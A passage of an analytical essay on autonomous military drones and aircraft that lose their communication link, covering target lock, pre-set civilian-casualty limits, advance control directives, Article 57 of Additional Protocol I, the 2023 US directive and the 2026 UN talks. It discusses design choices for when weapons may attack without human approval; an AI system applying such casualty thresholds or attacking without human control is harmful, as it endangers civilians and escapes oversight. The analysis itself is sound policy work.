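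A designer can reduce these risks by making the lock expire after, say, 20 seconds, or by having the software break off the attack if the match becomes poor or a person enters the picture. The drone then needs somewhere safe to go, as it does when it holds fire. Such checks catch only what the software recognises, but a short time limit at least keeps the attack close in time to the human's decision.

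If the drone flies a long way after the link fails, it is no longer finishing an attack that a person began, and the risk grows quickly. An expert who spoke to UNN describes a procedure in which the operator guides the drone to the target's area and the drone then searches for the target by itself. He warns that if the drone flew 200 km by itself, an error could make it a threat to friendly forces or civilians.

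### When people choose the place and software chooses the target

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* summarises a New York Times investigation of the strike. Operators had sent the drone to that station, but on the final stretch it selected a target by itself, using software reportedly trained to recognise propane tanks. It failed to get round a building and exploded before it reached a tank.

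Ukrainian officers, and experts who examined wreckage, reported small Nvidia computers, no antennas for remote control, and unencrypted data that included pictures of the terrain and the categories of object to attack. A drone without such antennas cannot be controlled remotely, so its operators had planned from the start for it to operate without commands. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. Three days earlier, Serhii Beskrestnov had said that Russia was already using autonomous Molniya drones on a large scale in Zaporizhzhia, according to DSnews.ua (2026).

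Meduza's *NYT* (2026) describes the drone as guided entirely by the experimental system, which leaves out that people chose the target, a petrol station in a city, where anyone might be buying fuel. Better software wouldn't have made this order safe, because a drone that had reached the propane might well have killed more people.

Ukraine tried a similar method at the front about two years before Tyson (2026) reported it in *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers*. According to HuffPost Greece (2026), the drones flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes, then switched to a mode in which software searched for and attacked targets. The drones had no link and sent no video. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," said Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone maker who had supplied the technology.

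The evidence for these killings is weak. Kokhanovskyy did not supervise the test, and nobody recorded the attacks. Soldiers later sent piloted drones, found a couple of dead soldiers and a truck, and concluded that the autonomous drones had hit them. Kokhanovskyy said Ukraine ran the test once and never extended it, though he said the government was discussing with manufacturers whether to relax its rules.

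In that test, the commanders limited the attack by place and time but not by the amount of harm. Such an order can be acceptable if the area contains only enemy soldiers. Zając would allow something similar, since he suggests using autonomous weapons in zones that a commander has marked as free of civilians. But the drones attacked whatever they found, so whether the attack was acceptable depended on whether the area still contained only enemy soldiers ten minutes after launch.

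### A limit for one named target

A collateral limit lets the weapon attack without a human decision as long as it estimates that the harm will stay below a number a commander set beforehand. In the more cautious of Zając's two versions, the commander sets the number for one particular target, after judging with their staff what destroying it would gain and how much expected harm would be excessive. The weapon then attacks if it can keep the expected harm within that limit. People have already made the moral judgment, and the weapon only estimates the harm and compares it with the limit.

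Zając thinks this differs little from current practice. A pilot on a planned strike also follows conditions set by a senior commander, and often doesn't know how much the target matters to the wider plan. Zając quotes Homayounnejad's view that someone in this position should halt an attack on their own only if the civilian harm would be extreme.

Zając gives the judgment an "expiry date" that depends on the target. A rail link that matters to enemy supplies will probably matter as much tomorrow, but a building at the centre of the enemy's defences may lose its importance within an hour. He suggests a weapon should keep to the timescale of a piloted strike, which usually follows the order within hours, or perhaps a day.

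A simple model turns this into a number. If half of all judgments about a type of target are out of date after a time T, and they go out of date at a steady rate, then the share still valid after a time t is

2^(−t/T)

A commander who wants at least 90% of her judgments to be valid should let them expire after about 0.15 × T. The values of T below are invented.

| Target | Half the judgments are out of date after | Expiry time |
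|---|---|---|
| Rail link | 10 days | 36 hours |
| Air-defence vehicle | 10 hours | 90 minutes |
| Building at the centre of a defence | 1 hour | 9 minutes |

A limit depends less on old information than a late approval does, because the aircraft estimates the harm again just before it fires. Only the commander's view of the gain is out of date, whereas a late approval also relies on her old picture of the farmyard.

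### A price tag for a type of target

A limit for a named target can't help at the farmhouse, because nobody knew the vehicle was there. For targets that a weapon finds by itself, Zając proposes what its critics call a "price tag". Every few days, commanders would decide how many civilian deaths to accept for destroying, for example, a typical tank in a given sector. The weapon would attack any tank it found there if its estimate of civilian deaths was no higher than that number.

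The proposal rests on William Boothby's idea, adopted by Zając, that people can know part of a target's value in advance. Destroying a tank leaves the enemy with one fewer, which has some value whatever the commander's plan. The plan may make the tank worth more, but the weapon can't take the plan into account, so the value set in advance should leave out that extra worth. Zając concludes that the weapon would routinely undervalue its targets and attack more cautiously than a human would.

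That conclusion holds only if commanders base the casualty limit on the lowest plausible value. Suppose that, with full knowledge, a commander would accept 0.5 expected casualties for 60% of the air-defence vehicles in a sector and 0.2 for another 30%. The remaining 10% are wrecks or dummies, for which she would accept none. A limit set at her average of 0.36 would be too high for 40% of the vehicles, while a limit of 0.2 would be too high only for the wrecks and dummies.

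Zając considers the risk that the weapon attacks an abandoned vehicle. He argues that people under pressure make the same mistake, that commanders must allow for it, and that destroying the vehicle at least stops the enemy from recovering it. This is reasonable for abandoned vehicles, but dummies are a harder problem because the enemy can build as many as it likes and put them beside houses.

A price for each target also doesn't limit the total harm, and headquarters can't see that total grow while the link is down. The commander could instead set a limit for the sector and give each aircraft a fixed share of it. If the limit were 2 expected casualties and there were ten aircraft, each would have to stop once it had used its share of 0.2. Some aircraft would use none of their share, but this method works without any link between them.

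### The objections to a price tag

Zając quotes Marcus Wagner's claim that nobody can determine in advance how much destroying a radar installation at a particular moment is worth. Zając agrees that nobody can do this before knowing anything about the particular war or battle, but he thinks it is possible a few hours before the attack. If it weren't, he argues, armed forces couldn't use artillery or torpedoes either, since time passes between launch and impact.

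The artillery comparison does not fully support Zając's argument, because a shell is in the air for a minute or two and a torpedo usually runs for well under an hour, while commanders would set the price only every few days. Mines do act on decisions that are days or years old, but that is one of the reasons treaties restrict them. Zając can reply that commanders would adjust the period to the circumstances. That defeats Wagner's objection in principle, but where the front moves quickly, the price must change often, and the weapon receives the changes over the same link that the enemy is jamming. The price therefore needs an expiry time too, after which the weapon holds fire.

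Daniele Amoroso fears that fixing how many civilians each target is worth would trivialise proportionality by making it purely quantitative. Besides Wagner, he cites Louise Doswald-Beck, who calls it "impossible to state that a factory is worth x civilians". Zając agrees that nobody can defend a precise number such as 241. But he thinks most reasonable people would find killing a hundred civilians to destroy one tank excessive, and would usually not think the same of killing one civilian. If even such broad judgments were impossible, he argues, no commander or court could apply the proportionality rule.

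He is right about that, but his examples leave everything between 1 and 100 open, and a weapon must be given a single number. The commander can avoid most of the disputed range by choosing a figure near the bottom, but bias towards their own plans and troops will tempt commanders to go higher. "Usually not excessive" also means that one death is sometimes excessive, in cases that the weapon can't recognise.

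Amoroso's last objection is that a price tag prevents a careful estimate of the harm, because some civilians and objects deserve more weight than others and some attacks cause indirect harm. Zając refuses to value children's lives above those of other civilians because he thinks ranking civilians would make some groups easier to target. He points out that military staffs already have to weigh buildings and power stations before an attack, because a pilot can't tell a water-treatment plant from any other building. His reply answers the objection fairly well if the commander sets separate limits for deaths, injuries and different kinds of damage.

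Zając also denies that it is inhuman to follow a formula that thoughtful people wrote in advance. Doctors use such rules for triage, and few people would have wanted local physicians to distribute COVID vaccines by intuition. This is a good argument for consistency, but a vaccination plan distributes a benefit among people the planners want to help, and a doctor can still see the patient. The family in the farmhouse gains nothing from the formula, and no one on the attacker's side can see them when the weapon applies it.

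These objections don't rule out a low price for a short period in a thinly populated sector, but they are much stronger against a price that covers a whole front for days.

### A pilot with old orders

If a target's importance changes after launch and no one can reach the weapon, it may carry out a disproportionate attack. In a footnote, Zając compares this with pilots or submariners who lose contact and act on obsolete instructions, and he regards the machine's attack as "no more criminal" than theirs. He likewise compares a weapon that doesn't receive news of the enemy's surrender in time to a soldier who hasn't heard.

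The comparison supports only the point that an order doesn't become wrong just because it is old, and that a commander who couldn't have known about a change hasn't done wrong by failing to pass it on.

But a pilot can respond to things that her orders left out. If she sees that the vehicle is a wreck or that a wedding party has arrived at the farmhouse, she can break off the attack. A soldier who never heard about the surrender can still see a white flag. Even Homayounnejad's strict rule lets the pilot stop when the harm would be extreme, and a human matters most in those cases. The submariner is more like the machine, because she often knows her target only from its sound.

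If 200 aircraft carry the same outdated price, they may all make the same mistake on the same night, whereas one pilot who misreads an old order makes one bad attack. The commander also knows before launch that she is sending these aircraft into jamming, so she can't treat the silence as bad luck, as she might if a pilot's radio failed.

The machine does have some advantages over the pilot. It isn't afraid, so it can fly lower and look longer, and Zając adds that it can hold back in danger when nobody could ask a person to. These advantages may outweigh the pilot's common sense on a simple mission in an empty area, but probably not beside an occupied house.

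### Advance control directives

In *Meaningful Human Command*, the philosopher and cognitive scientist Kate Devitt (2023) proposes a fuller way of deciding in advance, which she calls an advance control directive. It governs what an autonomous system may do during a specified period when humans can't communicate with it or intervene. She models it on the advance care directive, in which patients record which treatments they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves.

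Before the directive is signed, the commander, legal advisers, engineers, decision scientists and people with operational experience run the mission in simulation. They slow down events too fast for a human to follow and speed up those that would be too dull. They use the results to work out what the system should do in each situation. During the mission, the system compares what its sensors detect with the situations in the directive, acts as the directive specifies, and keeps a record to send when the link returns.

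The directive would describe the system and its weaknesses, the conditions in which it may operate, the missions it may carry out, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and who is responsible for what. It should also cover failures to act. For example, Devitt asks whether an unmanned vessel should reveal its position to help people on a stranded boat. The directive could also include Zając's price tag, and would then record who chose the number, on what advice, and how long it applies.

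Devitt argues that an autonomous weapon ought to have a directive if its use is justified, but she takes no position on whether any particular weapon is. Her less controversial examples include robots that search for trapped miners and torpedoes sent to disable a ship. She also holds that a commander who signs based on partial or misleading information has not really made the decision, just as a patient who lacks the relevant facts has not really consented. For the aircraft, the facts a commander needs would include how often its software misses people indoors.

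Devitt acknowledges a warning in the medical comparison. She cites a review that found extensive evidence that advance care directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because conditions near the end of life change quickly and conversations rarely cover what actually happens. She replies that machines, unlike people, can be limited to a few functions that planners can foresee, and won't change their minds.

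Her reply works for a torpedo in an empty sea, but the surroundings in a village are hard to foresee, and limiting the machine does nothing to limit them. Patients also have a relative or doctor at the bedside who can interpret the directive when it doesn't quite fit, while the aircraft has nobody. If directives often disappoint even with an interpreter present, they will probably do worse without one. Devitt proposes the method but doesn't test it, so its main proven merit is modest. It would force people to discuss what should happen before the weapon loses contact, and leave a record of who decided what.

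### Ten minutes of silence at the farmhouse

The aircraft has now circled for ten minutes since its request. The vehicle is still beside the farmhouse, and nobody has come out.

If the aircraft's orders are to hold fire, it flies a few kilometres towards headquarters, repeats the request and comes back. It keeps doing this until its fuel runs low, then flies home. By the earlier figures, letting the vehicle escape leads to fewer expected deaths than attacking it beside the house, unless the transport with 20 people on board is about to pass. The aircraft lacks the commander's information about the transport.

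Target lock does not help here because the commander never chose this vehicle. Even if she had approved the attack ten minutes ago, before the link failed, that approval should have expired by now.

With a collateral limit, the result depends on how high the limit is. Suppose that before take-off she set it at 0.1 expected casualties for any air-defence vehicle in the sector. The aircraft's estimate was 0.4 at first and has fallen to 0.3, because ten minutes without a sign of life make it less likely that the family is at home. That is still above the limit, so the aircraft holds fire.

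However, the estimate will keep falling if the software treats every further ten minutes without a sign of life as new evidence. It drops to 0.21, then 0.14, and after 40 minutes to 0.09. The aircraft may now attack, although nothing has changed at the farmhouse. A family hiding in the cellar would be just as invisible in the fourth ten minutes as in the first. The designer should therefore limit how far watching alone can lower the estimate.

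The commander could also have prepared for the transport by raising the limit to 2 for the half hour when it was due to pass. If fog then delayed the transport by an hour, she would know but couldn't tell the aircraft. It would attack beside the farmhouse when there was no transport to protect, and hold fire when the transport was in danger.

The low limit of 0.1 works best if the vehicle drives away. Once it is clear of the house, the expected harm falls to 0.04, and the aircraft can attack without an answer. That figure assumes the software has identified the vehicle correctly. If it might be a lorry with two farm workers inside, each with a 90% chance of being harmed, the probability that the identification is correct would have to be about 97% to keep the expected harm within the limit.

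## What law and policy require of the link

If an aircraft attacks within a collateral limit while its link is down, nobody can stop it. No rule in the law of war expressly forbids this or requires an attacker to keep a working link to a weapon. The closest rule is in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that protects civilians in war. Russia and Ukraine are parties to it. The United States, Israel and Türkiye are not, although customary law contains similar rules.

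Under Article 57, attackers must take constant care to spare civilians. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military and take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. Paragraph 2(b) also requires the attacker to cancel or suspend an attack, even once it is under way, if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive.

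Suppose the aircraft has permission to attack within a collateral limit, and a villager phones headquarters to say a large family has just returned to the farmhouse. The commander orders the aircraft to hold fire, but jamming blocks the order. Whether anyone has broken the law depends on how one reads paragraph 2(b).

### Who has to cancel the attack?

The paragraph can be read as binding only people who can act on what they know. The United Kingdom took this view when it ratified the Protocol in 1998, stating that the duty covers only those with the authority and the practical possibility to cancel or suspend the attack. The treaty doesn't mention feasibility in this paragraph, but the customary rule requires each side to do "everything feasible" to cancel the attack.

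On this reading the commander has done nothing wrong, provided she tried everything that might work. A short order sent slowly can get through jamming that blocks faster transmissions, so one failed attempt at a high data rate would not be enough. She might also have to ask a unit closer to the aircraft to relay the order. She therefore has to do more when the link is very weak than when there is no link.

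This reading is a problem because it lets an attacker escape the duty by choosing a weapon that cannot receive orders. The Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia reportedly had no antennas for remote control. If so, its operators could not have called it off, and under this reading paragraph 2(b) would not have applied to them.

The other reading treats the duty to cancel as a limit on the choice of weapon. Most of the argument for it comes from *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The ICRC holds that instructions issued before an attack are not a sufficient precaution on their own, because the duty to cancel continues afterwards. It adds that using an autonomous weapon does not excuse an attacker from taking a precaution that would have been feasible with a different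 weapon. If an attacker could have used a weapon that lets a human intervene before the strike, the law may require it. Between two autonomous weapons, the law may require the one that a human can deactivate quickly.

The ICRC's argument depends on what else the attacker could have used. It doesn't take this reading to its limit, which would outlaw every weapon that nobody can recall, including artillery shells and unguided bombs. No state accepts such a ban. For the farmhouse, the alternatives might include a drone on a cable, a second aircraft to relay messages, or a crewed aircraft, whose crew would have to face the air-defence vehicle. If jamming, distance and danger rule out all of these, the rule on choosing weapons would not by itself forbid the commander to use one she can't recall, though she could still decide not to attack.

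The two readings apply most naturally to different moments, so they conflict less than they seem to. After the link has failed, the law can hardly require the commander to do the impossible. But before launch she knows that the enemy may jam the aircraft, and she is responsible for choosing a weapon she may be unable to stop. Applied this way, the readings keep artillery lawful but give an attacker no legal advantage for leaving the receiver out of a weapon.

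The aircraft's camera may also detect a child when no human can see one. The law places its duties on people, so this detection alone doesn't make the child's presence apparent to the commander. But if she could have ordered the aircraft to break off the attack whenever it detects a person near the target, not giving that order might itself breach the duty to take precautions before the attack.

### When the attack begins

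The duty to cancel applies to an attack, and lawyers disagree about when an attack by an autonomous weapon begins. In the ICRC's view, it begins when a human activates the weapon, after which the weapon can select and engage targets with no further human input. Others hold that it begins only when the weapon selects a particular target. If an aircraft searches for six hours before it finds its target, the duty to cancel covers all six hours on the ICRC's view and perhaps only the last few seconds on the other.

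Short messages have a legal advantage under the ICRC's reasoning. If the aircraft must wait for a "yes", it still needs human input, so the attack begins only when the commander sends her approval. By then she knows which vehicle the aircraft has found and that a farmhouse stands beside it. If the aircraft may act within a collateral limit, the attack begins before she knows either fact. The ICRC therefore expects her to assess in advance every strike the weapon might make, across the whole area and period in which it is active, accounting for any changes she could reasonably foresee.

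That task quickly becomes unmanageable. Suppose the aircraft flies at 150 km/h and may keep attacking for some time after it loses its link. The table shows how far it could fly in that time and how many houses lie within that distance if there is one per square kilometre.

| Time allowed after the link fails | Distance | Houses within reach |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 5 km | About 80 |
| 10 minutes | 25 km | About 2,000 |
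| 1 hour | 150 km | About 71,000 |

The area grows with the square of the time, so five times as long means 25 times as many houses. A boundary that the aircraft may not cross stops this growth, which is why proposals for regulation usually combine limits on time and area. Circumstances inside the boundary can still change, so the time limit is still needed.

### Shells, torpedoes and mines

Artillery shows that the law tolerates weapons nobody can recall once fired. The crew chooses where a shell will land, and it arrives within a minute or two. If they learn that civilians have entered the area, they can suspend the attack by not firing the next shell.

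A torpedo travels for longer and may find its target by itself. Some torpedoes trail a wire through which the submarine can steer them, and continue with their own sonar if the wire breaks. In 1907, a Hague convention banned torpedoes that do not become harmless after missing their target, so that they would not endanger other ships. It did not require any means of recalling a torpedo.

Mines can remain dangerous for much longer, and the rules for them are more exact. A 1996 protocol requires at least 90% of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves within 30 days. A backup must then disable the rest, so that no more than one in 1,000 of the original mines still works after 120 days. Most states have since banned anti-personnel mines altogether. The ICRC wants a similar arrangement for autonomous weapons that a human cannot deactivate. They would need an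 effective mechanism to destroy or neutralise themselves, and a backup that switches them off once they no longer serve their military purpose.

These precedents suggest that a weapon without a link can be lawful if people chose its target and it strikes soon afterwards, or if it reliably becomes harmless. An aircraft that searches a sector for hours is more like a mine than a shell, because its commander doesn't know what it will attack or when. Unlike a mine or a shell, it can check its target again just before it fires, though only as well as its software allows.

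### The US directive

The Department of Defense's 2023 directive doesn't require a working link or, in general, a human in the loop. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to complete an attack within a time and an area consistent with the commander's intentions. A weapon that can't do this must end the engagement or obtain further input from its operator before continuing.

Suppose the commander permits attacks on air-defence vehicles in one sector until six o'clock, and the link fails at five. The aircraft may continue attacking within those limits for another hour. The lost link matters only at six, when the aircraft has to stop because it can't receive new instructions.

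The directive's definition of a failure includes jamming and degraded communications, alongside software errors and decoys. Designers must minimise the probability and consequences of failures, and testers must check that a weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts. But the department states that minimising failures doesn't mean never attacking in order to keep the risk as low as possible. The directive therefore doesn't require a weapon to hold fire whenever the enemy jams it.

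One of the department's ethical principles for AI, which the directive incorporates, calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that shows unintended behaviour. The principle doesn't specify whether a person must be able to do this by radio or whether an onboard mechanism is enough. Operators also need clear procedures for switching functions on and off, but these are of little use if the order can't reach the weapon.

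Supervision matters more for deciding who must approve a weapon. Three senior officials normally have to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the armed forces receive it. An exception covers operator-supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming missiles and similar objects. By definition, an operator must be able to stop such a system before it does unacceptable damage, even if the weapon fails. That is fairly easy on a ship, where a short cable may connect the operator to the gun. The exception does not cover an aircraft that hunts over enemy territory, so the aircraft needs senior approval if it can select its own targets. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

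The directive also excludes munitions that an operator guides manually, such as laser- and wire-guided ones. This exclusion would probably cover a fibre-optic drone that its pilot steers until impact. If the drone can also lock on to a target and finish the attack after the fibre breaks, the exclusion is less likely to apply. The drone would then probably count as semi-autonomous, because the directive's definition of that category includes software that homes in on a target the operator has selected.

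The first version of the directive, issued in 2012, required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to make sure that, if communications were degraded or lost, the weapons would not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already chosen. The 2023 version has no such clause.

Dropping the 2012 rule on lost links has less effect than it might seem, because a weapon meant to pick its own targets once the link fails has an autonomous mode and therefore needs senior approval. The 2012 version also let senior officials approve weapons outside its standard categories. The change did remove an explicit instruction to designers. Under the 2012 version, if a fault made a jammed drone choose a new target, its design would have broken a rule written for that situation. Now the fault would come under the general duty to minimise failures.

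All of this describes the January 2023 version. The June 2026 presidential memorandum set a September deadline for updating it. That deadline has passed, so anyone who relies on these clauses should check for a newer text.

### How much control the ICRC and states want

The ICRC says militaries already supervise almost all their autonomous weapons in real time and mostly use them where there are no civilians. Many are fixed in place. The ICRC wants a treaty that turns much of this practice into law. It would ban autonomous weapons that are too unpredictable or that target people. It would restrict the rest to certain types of target, limit how long, how widely and how often they may strike, and confine them to places without civilians. People would also have to supervise these weapons effectively and be able to intervene and deactivate them in time, or, where necessary, the weapons would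 need a mechanism to destroy or neutralise themselves.

So even the ICRC does not require a working link in every case. Its proposed ban on use near civilians is the stricter requirement. An autonomous attack on the vehicle beside the farmhouse would violate it even if the commander had perfect video and could stop the aircraft at any moment. The proposed limits apply to weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention, so they would not cover an attack that she approved by short message, or a target lock by itself.

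States disagree about how much control a human must keep after launch. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an unofficial transcript of a September 2026 meeting, the Austrian delegate said that humans must always remain in control of autonomous weapons and called for negotiations on a new protocol. The Russian delegate also called human control important, but wanted each state to decide what form it takes and saw no convincing case for new restrictions. Britain and China both asked for a new mandate that could win broad agreement, but did not say there how a human should supervise a weapon.

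Türkiye took a position that bears more directly on lost links. According to a United Nations transcript from earlier that month, its delegate said that references to human control and judgment should not be read as requiring constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use, and wanted to allow autonomous functions within limits that a human had authorised beforehand. By that reasoning, a commander who, before take-off, sets the type of target, the area and the hours of operation has already exercised control, even if jamming later cuts the link. It is hard to see how she would still be in control under Austria's view, since the aircraft could no longer receive her commands.

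Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the chair of the UN talks had asked governments whether "context-appropriate human judgement and control" could be exercised indirectly, before a system selects and engages a target. The phrase appealed to negotiators partly because it allowed either answer. But if an aircraft has no link, humans can exercise control only in advance.

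### The text from the UN talks

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) spent three years on a list of elements for a possible agreement. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the December 2025 draft, would ban the use of such weapons if attackers can't anticipate and limit their effects as the law requires. It would also have states limit a weapon's types of target, how long and over what area it operates, and how many attacks it may carry out by itself.

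That draft says states should make sure that humans can deactivate the weapons in a timely manner "and/or" that the weapons contain mechanisms to destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves. The "or" would make a weapon that shuts down after a set time acceptable even if it had no link at all. The word "should" weakens the measure further.

In August 2026 the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called the next draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, but objected that it did not ban weapons that target people and no longer restricted autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then goes back to carrying civilians. A weapon sent to attack the bus could arrive after the soldiers have left. A lost link increases this danger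 because nobody can send the weapon an update. The air-defence vehicle, by contrast, remains a military object, though its surroundings and its value may change.

Human Rights Watch (2026), commenting on a late draft, asked states to keep two measures: the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon, and assurances that only a human can change its targets and mission. The second measure would stop an aircraft from widening its own search because it had lost contact. A commander might still be allowed to authorise a wider search in advance, and Türkiye's statement seems designed to keep that possibility open.

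The group adopted its report by consensus on the night of 4 to 5 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment. After Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes, references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability were removed. Human Rights Watch does not list deactivation among the deletions, but the wording on it may still have changed. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the text is non-binding and that the United States sought flexibility on how to exercise human judgment.

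The removal of the words "reliability" and "predictability" matters for a weapon that may lose its link. While the link works, an operator may catch the software's mistakes. Once it fails, civilians depend on how the weapon behaves by itself, so its reliability matters most then. The duty to anticipate and limit the weapon's effects still implies some testing, but an explicit requirement would have been harder to ignore.

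The group also agreed on a description of these weapons that differs from the US approach. Hours before the report's adoption, the chair explained that the description depends on what a system is capable of doing, not on its purpose or main function. It would therefore probably cover the aircraft over the farmhouse even while it has orders to wait for a "yes", although the US directive may treat the aircraft as semi-autonomous in that use. The UN approach makes sense for weak links because losing the link may be what leads the aircraft to use a capability it had not been using.

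Like the US directive, the chair distinguished between a group of targets that people have identified and a category within which the system chooses. Target lock on a vehicle that the operator picked would seem to fall under the first, and an order to attack any air-defence vehicle in the sector under the second.

### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW's members met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the report. In resolution 80/57, the UN General Assembly had already urged them to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations". According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, and around 100 countries supported binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The News' *UN talks fail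 to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) points out that the CCW works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision.

On 21 November the conference agreed on a compromise. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that government experts have two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement and said a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one. It pointed to a resolution in the General Assembly's First Committee the month before, in which 163 states had called for negotiations.

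The compromise adds no duty to keep a link working. Until states agree on something more, a commander who sends a weapon into jamming has to follow the existing law of war, her own country's policy and her rules of engagement.

### What the rules mean for a weapon that may lose its link

The effect of these rules depends on what the weapon does after the link fails. The table compares the three fallbacks for an aircraft that has lost its link.

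| Fallback | Article 57 | US directive (2023) | Treaty the ICRC wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | No attack to cancel | Permitted | Limits on autonomous attacks do not apply |
| Target lock | Precautions before launch; cancel if anyone still can | Semi-autonomous; normally no senior review | Not autonomous because of the lock alone |
| Collateral limit | On the ICRC's view, assess every possible strike before activation | Autonomous; senior review, and limits of time and area | Only away from civilians, with deactivation from outside or on board |

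The second and third rows differ widely, even though nobody can stop the weapon in either case. Under the law and the policies, whether a human chose the target matters more than whether she can still call off the attack. That is reasonable when impact follows within seconds. But if a drone flew for ten minutes after locking onto a target, much could change around the target, and the drone would still count as semi-autonomous under the US directive. Article 57 would give more protection in this case, because its duty to take precautions applies however the weapon is classified.

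For the experts who will draft the new instrument, the choice between "and" and "or" in the phrase "and/or" may matter more than the definition of an autonomous weapon. With "or", an aircraft with a reliable timer could keep attacking without contact until the timer runs out. Choosing "and" would also require that a human be able to deactivate the aircraft in time. Nobody can guarantee that under heavy jamming, so the aircraft would have to stop attacking on its own as soon as it lost contact.
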